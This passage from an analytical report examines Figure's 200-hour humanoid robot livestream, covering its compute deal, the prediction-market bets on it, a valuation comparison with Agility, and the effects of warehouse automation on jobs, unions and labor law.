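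Accounts of the deal differ on who has committed to what. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) reports that Nscale is committing the computing resources, while according to Koetsier's headline, Figure is committing the money. A supplier can reserve machines for a customer who is not bound to pay for all of them, so the difference could amount to billions of dollars if Figure runs short of cash. If Figure has to pay the full $3.5 billion, over five years for example, it would owe $700 million a year. The cash it held in November would cover less than three years of those payments, even if it spent nothing on salaries or robots.

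The deal shows that Figure intends to train much larger models, and that Nscale thinks it has a fair chance of being paid. It is weaker evidence of demand for the robots, because Figure is the buyer in the deal.

### Betting on the counter

During the livestream, people bet on the robots at Polymarket, a website where users trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. A price of 69 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 69%. Supporters see such markets as forecasting tools, but Fortune observed that most users seem to see them as another way to gamble.

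The first sizeable bet was on how many packages the robots would handle in the planned eight-hour shift. It drew 115 traders, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. Polymarket's *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robot in 8 Hours?* shows that the robots passed 10,250 but did not reach 10,500. That works out to between 2.74 and 2.81 seconds per package, about 3 to 5% faster than their average over the full 200 hours. The count still came from Figure's counter, though people with money at stake were now watching it.

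Another bet was on how long the robots would run without failure. Unlike Adcock's statements, it defined failure. According to Struct, a failure began when the package counter did not rise for two minutes. Dropping boxes would not in itself count, but a stall that long would, even if no hardware had broken.

On 17 May, a contract that paid if the robots lasted at least 200 hours was trading at about 69 cents. By around 11 that night in California, it had fallen to 1 cent and the contract for a run of between 100 and 200 hours had jumped to 99 cents, according to *The market moved* by Orrery, which tracks prediction markets. The robots had passed 100 hours that afternoon, and traders evidently believed that the counter had stopped for two minutes at some point in the next eight hours or so.

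The robots may not have been at fault. The contest with the intern took place the same day, and starting or ending it could have interrupted the count. If a robot did stall for two minutes, it would have sorted only about 40 fewer packages. But a two-minute stop is longer than any pause viewers described, and Figure didn't mention one. The collapse in the price is the best outside sign that "zero failures" left out at least one real stoppage, though it doesn't establish the cause.

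A later contract was on whether the demonstration would run without failure until the evening of 21 May. According to Orrery, it stood at 82 cents about seven hours before the deadline, with only $2,700 traded. Presumably it covered a new period, because otherwise the earlier stop would have settled it.

The largest bet was on the package total by 10 p.m. Eastern time on 21 May, almost exactly 200 hours after the start. By about 18 May, traders had exchanged $139,390 of these contracts, and Polymarket's *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robots* gave an 86% chance of at least 225,000 packages and a 31% chance of at least 250,000. The traders had judged it well, since at the pace of the first 81 hours the robots would have finished with about 250,300, making the chance of reaching 250,000 close to 50% even if nothing went wrong. Figure's final count was 249,560, short by 440 packages,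 or about 21 minutes of work.

Anyone at Figure who chose when to swap robots or end the stream could have influenced these results. There is no sign that anybody exploited this, but it is a reason not to treat the prices as an outside audit. Some of the markets were also tiny. Only 25 traders bet on whether the robots would fail within the first eight hours, and they exchanged $602 in all. All of the bets were about a counter, and none were about whether a warehouse would pay for the robots.

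### Agility's price and accounts

Agility is the nearest public comparison. In June 2026 it agreed to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public and then merges with a private business, which takes its place on the stock exchange (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). The plan valued Agility at $2.5 billion before the new money, according to Verdict. Investors liked it at first, and Churchill's shares rose 23% that day to close at $12.77 (Humanoid Guide, *Agility Robotics SPAC deal would take Digit to Nasdaq*).

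Agility expected to raise more than $620 million and ended up with about $465 million before expenses. *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026* (Turoczy, 2026) lists $164 million from Churchill's trust account, $201 million at $10 a share from investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million that Agility had already received since announcing the merger. A SPAC's shareholders can ask for their money back before a merger, and these redemptions probably explain most of the shortfall. More than 84% of the votes cast were in favour of the deal, but shareholders can generally vote for a merger and still take their cash out, so the redemptions are a better measure of their enthusiasm than the vote.

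Agility's shares opened at $11.26 on 5 November, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026). On the afternoon of 18 November they were trading at $6.94, according to FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*. Foxconn and the others who had paid $10 a share were down 31%. At $6.94, the part of the company valued at $2.5 billion in June was worth about $1.7 billion.

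The shares lost 24% in the last week of that decline alone. That same week GXO, Agility's best-known customer, announced an agreement for up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik. The news may have frightened some shareholders, but shares in companies that list through a SPAC often fall soon afterwards.

According to Crowe, Agility had an operating loss of $140 million on sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and used about $100 million in cash. The June valuation was nearly 1,400 times its 2025 sales. That ratio isn't very informative, because almost all of the value depends on robots that Agility has yet to build.

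The order for 1,000 Digit 5 robots is a better basis. Agility cautions in its filings that the $300 million total "is not a measure of current period revenue", as GeekWire noted. Dynamo, a venture investor, divided that total by 1,000 robots and three years and got about $100,000 per robot per year, almost exactly Agility's standard rent. So the customer is subscribing to the robots, and Agility must build and own each one before earning anything from it. Dynamo estimates that parts for all 1,000 robots will cost about $150 million, excluding installation. Agility's reported revenue will also be lower than the standard rent because it has to subtract the value of the share warrants it gives the customer.

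If the whole order goes ahead, it will bring in a little under $100 million a year. The $2.5 billion valuation is about 25 times that amount, which is still high for revenue from a single customer that has some other tie to the company. At the 2025 rate of spending, the $465 million in new capital would last Agility more than four years, although building a thousand robots will use it up faster. Rojas reports that Agility has cautioned that widespread deployment will take years.

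### What would make Figure worth more

Figure's valuation is nearly 16 times the one Agility received in June, and more than 22 times what the same stake in Agility was worth on 18 November. Yet Agility's robots have spent far more hours at customers' sites. Paid work so far can't explain the difference, so Figure's investors must expect the company to grow much larger.

The table shows roughly how much larger, assuming that Figure rents out its robots and that investors value it at ten times its annual rental income. That multiple is generous for a company that has to build and repair machines. The middle column shows how many rented robots would support the present valuation. Investors in a risky company normally want more than their money back, so the last column shows how many it would take for the valuation to triple to $117 billion, a return of about 25% a year over five years. The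 calculation leaves out any new shares Figure sells during that time.

| Monthly rent per robot | Robots for $39 billion | Robots for $117 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8,500, Agility's price | 38,000 | 115,000 |
| $2,000 | 163,000 | 488,000 |
| $300, Adcock's 2025 target | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |

Figure's factory looks almost able to supply the robots in the top row, since the company says it could make 40,000 a year at full rate. But few customers are likely to pay the price in that row for a robot that feeds a sorter. At $2,000 a month, a price at which the robot could compete with a worker on two shifts, Figure would need about 160 times as many robots as it had built by early November, all of them rented out, to support its current valuation.

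Optimists answer that a single model will learn many jobs, so Figure will not have to win each market separately. Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*, written before the livestream and after a visit to the company, claims that the gap between doing one task well and doing everything a person can do is "collapsing at exponential speeds". If that is right, the home is the obvious place to find enough customers. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so 488,000 robots would be fewer than one for every 250.

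The argument has some merit. Helix 2.5 transferred some of what it had learned to homes it had never seen, and a company that solved housework would be worth far more than $39 billion. But Metatrends' main evidence was that Figure's robots had worked for 67 hours with one error, which it said made them a product and no longer a demo. At three seconds per package, that would be one error in about 80,000 packages, while viewers of the May livestream estimated one in a hundred. The 67-hour claim probably counted only breakdowns, but customers also care about sorting errors.

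Skeptics point to how few customers have paid for Figure's robots. The company has named two, BMW and Catalyst, and neither has disclosed an order. In October 2026 Forbes published an investigation into the gap between Figure's promises and its results. A Chinese article that drew on it called Figure's $39 billion valuation part of a "triple bubble". Forbes also looked into a BMW promotional video in which, by BMW's account, one of the four robots was working. The video is the same kind of exaggeration that Fortune had reported 18 months earlier. Such exaggeration matters more to investors than to warehouse managers, who can watch the robot before signing a contract.

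The skeptics' case is stronger for the next two or three years. Even if Figure made fast progress in homes, it would still have to organise safety tests, repairs and support before it could rent out hundreds of thousands of robots. Over ten years the optimists could still be right, and a venture investor can wait that long. Shareholders in a listed company are often less patient, and they also get to see the accounts. Figure does not have to publish its accounts, which would show how many of its thousand robots earn any rent.

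## What commentators on labor made of it

Many viewers of the livestream were thinking about jobs. One wrote on YouTube, "Guys, we're cooked." The Financial News' *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), a Korean article from 16 May, collected such comments, including a prediction that part-time parcel work would "disappear into legend". Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer, and many Koreans have worked casual shifts in its warehouses.

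The reporter, Kim Seong-hwan, thought the video had effectively proved that the robot could work like a human. But he described "Gary" working for about eight hours before "Frank" took over, much longer than the stints other viewers saw. His readers would have thought that one robot could cover a worker's whole shift, when Figure was using at least three.

The reaction in Poland was similar. In *Amerykanie pokazali coś, co mnie niepokoi* ("The Americans showed something that worries me"), Kowal (2026) admired the technology but was uneasy that the robot works 24 hours a day while a person needs breaks.

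### The OECD's entry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the livestream in a database because of the job fears. The database gathers news articles about AI and sorts the events into incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* classes the run as a hazard because nobody had been harmed but such robots could affect employment later.

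An AI system wrote the summary and the reasoning in the OECD entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The summary puts the robots in a warehouse, although they were at Figure's headquarters. It also gives a count of just over 10,000 packages, which the robots had reached within eight hours, so it probably draws on early coverage. The entry is evidence that the press reported people's fears, but not that anyone at the OECD investigated the run, estimated how many jobs were at risk, or found a worker who had lost one.

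### How many workers a station could replace

The argument for large job losses starts from the fact that a position on a belt running day and night must be staffed 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 full-time workers at 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays and sick leave. In May the robots kept roughly the pace that Figure assumes for a person, so robots at one station could in principle replace all of those workers.

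At a station that runs around the clock, three robots would replace about 4.2 workers, or 1.4 per robot. On two weekday shifts they would replace two people, and on one shift only one. The threat to jobs is therefore greatest at hubs that never close, where the robots also have the best chance of costing less than people. Job losses also depend on supervision. A hub with ten stations would lose about 38 of 42 jobs if one worker per shift could look after all ten, but none if every station needed its own attendant.

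RethinkX's *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument. The think tank, which forecasts technological disruption, expects robots to take over work one task at a time, beginning with tasks that are dangerous, dull or hard to staff. It says workers will move to more skilled tasks for a while, giving the false impression that robots only improve existing jobs. That could happen, but the forecast is hard to test because good news for workers in the early years would also fit it. Progress from one task to the next has been slow so far. Digit was still carrying totes at GXO's Georgia site after more than two years.

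Labour economists seem to have said little about the livestream. *Why WALL-E is the good scenario* (Daniel, 2026) quotes a television interview from three months before it, in which David Autor of MIT said of AI more generally that the question is which tasks within a job a machine takes over, and who benefits. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said at its 2026 economic summit that the bottom was not falling out of the job market. She was also talking about AI in general, and the national job market can be healthy while one occupation loses many jobs.

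Autor's distinction helps in assessing the most common reply to the job fears, Ayanna Howard's point that one task is not a whole job. She is right about what the robots can do, but workers can still lose their jobs to a robot that does only one task. Suppose 40 people at a hub each spend a quarter of their time feeding the sorter and the rest unloading trailers and clearing jams. Robots that only feed the sorter couldn't do any one person's whole job, but the hub could then run with 30 people. They could also do the whole job of someone who stands at the belt all day.

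### Unfilled jobs, turnover and injuries

Sellers and buyers of warehouse robots often say they can't find enough workers. *Robots Take On Warehousing's Hardest Jobs* (Prince, 2026), an article in a logistics trade magazine, opens with the claim that warehouse jobs are getting harder to fill. Prince's examples are FedEx, which is expanding its use of a robot that loads trailers, and Amazon, which is adding robotic arms.

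American warehousing and storage companies managed to increase employment from about 1.3 million early in 2020 to about 1.9 million in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though it slipped to around 1.8 million by 2025. Workers who move goods by hand earned roughly $18 an hour in 2024. A job that is hard to fill at $18 can be easy to fill at $25, so a "shortage" may partly reflect what employers are willing to pay. Some employers also have a reason to automate that doesn't depend on a shortage. Bloomberg describes the $9 billion automation plan at UPS, which includes the truck-unloading robots, as an attempt to raise profits by lowering labour costs.

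Turnover is a more convincing problem. The Bureau's monthly survey of hiring and quitting combines warehousing with transport and utilities, so it has no separate rate for warehouses. But The New York Times found in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce was turning over at about 150% a year even before the pandemic. Replacing staff that often means spending a lot on recruiting and training, which robots could reduce because they don't quit.

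High turnover also hides displacement. A warehouse that loses most of its workers every year can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer replacements. The people who would have taken those jobs lose out, but layoff counts don't include them. Such an employer therefore gives up little by promising that robots will not cause layoffs.

The argument that robots could prevent injuries is stronger. The Bureau recorded 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in warehousing and storage in 2021, about twice the private-sector average of 2.7. The intern who raced the robots was in pain after a single day. A machine that takes over the lifting and turning could spare people a good deal of pain, as long as their remaining work doesn't get faster. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that severe injuries were about 40% lower at Amazon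 warehouses with robots, but less serious ones were about 77% higher. Those robots mostly bring shelves to workers who stand still and pick from them, so they walk less and repeat the same movements more often. A humanoid that feeds a sorter might not have this effect, but the result is a good reason to check injury records before accepting that robots make a site safer.

### What earlier robots did to warehouse jobs

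The evidence on jobs also concerns older kinds of robots, because too few humanoids are working to affect employment statistics. American warehouse employment grew by nearly half between 2020 and 2022, while Amazon was adding wheeled robots in very large numbers. The boom in online shopping explains most of that growth, and employment might have grown even more without the robots.

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. A heavily automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have needed without the automation. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. But the people who wrote them had no obvious reason to exaggerate job losses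 to outsiders.

Inbound Logistics' *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* reports that Amazon plans to add 25,000 workers to its European warehouses in the coming years, alongside a new version of its wheeled robot Proteus. This is consistent with the American documents, because a company growing fast enough can hire thousands of people and still need fewer people per parcel.

In 2023, UPS opened a warehouse outside Louisville, Kentucky, that it planned to run with more than 3,000 robots and about 200 workers (Black, 2023). UPS expected the number of workers to rise, and these figures don't show how many people a conventional warehouse of that size would have employed.

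There is less research on pay. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers cut the share of an area's people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Most of those robots were fixed arms in factories, many of them making cars. The effects may differ in warehouses, especially if cheaper delivery leads people to order more.

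The evidence suggests that automated warehouses need noticeably fewer people for the same amount of work, and that growth has often made up for the lost jobs. Whether that continues depends more on demand for deliveries than on how long a robot can sort packages.

### What the companies promise their workers

Catalyst Brands says the robots at its Reno centre will do repetitive and physically demanding sorting and packing, "freeing associates to focus on higher-skill functions". It also promises to reduce physical strain and create "meaningful career pathways". It doesn't say how many jobs it will keep, how many people it will retrain, or what the higher-skill functions are. In the same announcement, Adcock calls the robots "a standardized labor solution" that companies can deploy instantly. Both descriptions could be true for a while, but companies usually buy machine labour so that they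 can pay for less human labour.

The stakes at Catalyst are small so far. It employs 60,000 people across 1,800 stores, according to Koetsier's *Figure Humanoid Robots Get Jobs With JCPenney, Aéropostale, Brooks Brothers*, but the announced agreement covers one distribution centre and leaves the best uses for the robots to be worked out. That hardly supports Koetsier's description of the agreement as a major integration rather than a small trial.

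Torka says BMW aims to "protect and most effectively utilize employees" while improving workplaces. The company sees humanoids as most useful for monotonous, strenuous or safety-critical work, and as an addition to its existing automation. Loading sheet metal for ten hours fits that description. However, BMW has not said what happened to the people who did this work before, and workers at Spartanburg have no union contract that could hold the company to its aim.

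The published details of GXO's agreements with Agility and Apptronik cover sites, tasks, rent and targets for the robots, but include no commitment about jobs. GXO might find such a commitment harder to keep than a retailer that runs its own warehouse, because it works under contract for customers, who may expect a share of any savings.

None of this shows that the three companies intend to cut staff. They may be sincere and still change their minds when a lease comes up for renewal. A binding commitment would have to specify something workers could check, such as a minimum number of jobs, a right to retraining at the same pay, or a share of the savings.

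### The strike at Hyundai

Hyundai workers sought a binding agreement on robots. In January 2026, their union in South Korea warned that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without an agreement between the union and management, The Korea Times (2026) reported. By June, robots had become an issue in the annual pay talks. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, reports that 92% of workers voted to authorise a strike and that they wanted a veto over the machines. The Korea Times reports that more than 86% of roughly 40,000 members voted in favour. The figures could both be right if 92% is the share of votes cast, which would mean a turnout of about 93%.

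Partial strikes began in mid-July. A Korean report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) called this the first time anywhere that humanoids had led to a stoppage at a car plant. Darth Sahara's *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026) reports that Hyundai rejected this description, saying that the union's demands were about pay and conditions and that Atlas would start work only in 2028, in the United States.

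Hyundai had a point, though it understated the robots' role. The strike was probably a pay dispute that fear of the robots made more bitter. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, names new technology as one of the key issues that delayed a deal. But 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and doesn't mention robots.

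The union stopped work for a total of 60 hours, including a full-day strike on 21 August, its first in ten years. Because the stoppages affected two shifts, the plants lost about 120 hours of production. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales.

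The union did not get the veto it wanted, but Hyundai agreed to "transparently share the progress" of new businesses and technologies, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports that the two sides must also discuss employment when new businesses start. This requirement is much weaker than a veto, since Hyundai can hold the discussion and then bring in the robots anyway.

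The deal's firmest term is a promise to hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as an exchange of job security for the pace of automation. If so, the union gained only modest job security. The new hires amount to about 1.3% of its membership, and some may only replace retirees, because none of the reported terms sets a minimum size for the workforce.

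World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is as hostile to the union's leaders as to the company, calls the pledges worthless. That goes too far, because a pledge with a number and a date gives workers something to enforce. The article makes a better point about scale. It reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade, so 500 hires would make up for about six months of cuts at that rate. Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast, according to 최, but only 48.4% of the whole membership voted for it.

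The first Atlas robots will work in Georgia, where the Korean contract doesn't apply. The union won't be seriously tested until Hyundai wants to bring them to Ulsan, its main Korean production site.

### American unions and proposed laws

The Teamsters, the American union that represents parcel workers at UPS, had sounded sceptical about automation before Figure's run. Futurism's *Journeyman's End* quotes a spokesman, Matt McQuaid, who said the union had been hearing "for at least 15 years" that driverless trucks were a year away. His scepticism about technology companies' forecasts is reasonable, but a union that waits for a machine to work well may have to negotiate after the employer has already bought it. Other union leaders in the article were trying to influence decisions earlier.

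In June 2026 Republican senator Josh Hawley attacked large AI companies, including Amazon, at the Teamsters' convention in Las Vegas, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). His Faster Labor Contracts Act, which had growing support in both parties, would set deadlines for bargaining after workers form a union, with arbitration if the two sides can't agree on a first contract. The bill isn't about robots, but it could help warehouse workers negotiate over them sooner. At Hyundai, an established union won only a right to information and 500 hires, even with a costly strike, so a first contract might not contain much more.

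A different bill, which Hawley introduced with Democratic senator Mark Warner in November 2025, would make large companies report jobs they cut because of AI and positions they decided not to fill. Reporting unfilled positions would matter most in warehouses, where high turnover lets employers reduce their workforce without layoffs. Neither bill would limit how many humanoids a company can use.

### Breaks, quotas and the law

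The contest in May was partly a comparison between a worker with legal protections and machines without them. ForkLog noted that the intern had a legal right to rest and lunch breaks. Without those breaks, he would probably have sorted more than a thousand additional packages, several times his winning margin.

In California, an employer normally owes time and a half after eight hours in a day, so a ten-hour shift costs 11 hours' wages unless the workers have agreed to longer days in a shorter week. The employer also pays payroll taxes and workplace injury insurance. A robot has other costs, such as rent, electricity and repairs, but no limit on its hours. Workers get breaks because people who work without them get hurt, though some will see the breaks as a handicap that automation removes.

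California also regulates the pace of warehouse work. Its warehouse quotas law, passed in 2021, requires employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must do per hour and what the penalty is for falling short. SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, reports that the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for alleged violations at two warehouses. The labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, said that undisclosed quotas push workers to skip breaks and can raise injury rates.

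Figure can set its robots to any pace without telling the state, but the law would still apply to the people around them. If a manager expected a worker to match the robots' 2.83 seconds per package, or to load a trailer as fast as a robot filled the belt, that would probably be a quota, and the worker would have a right to see it in writing. Workers may need this protection more when they share a line with robots, because the robots don't slow down towards the end of a shift.
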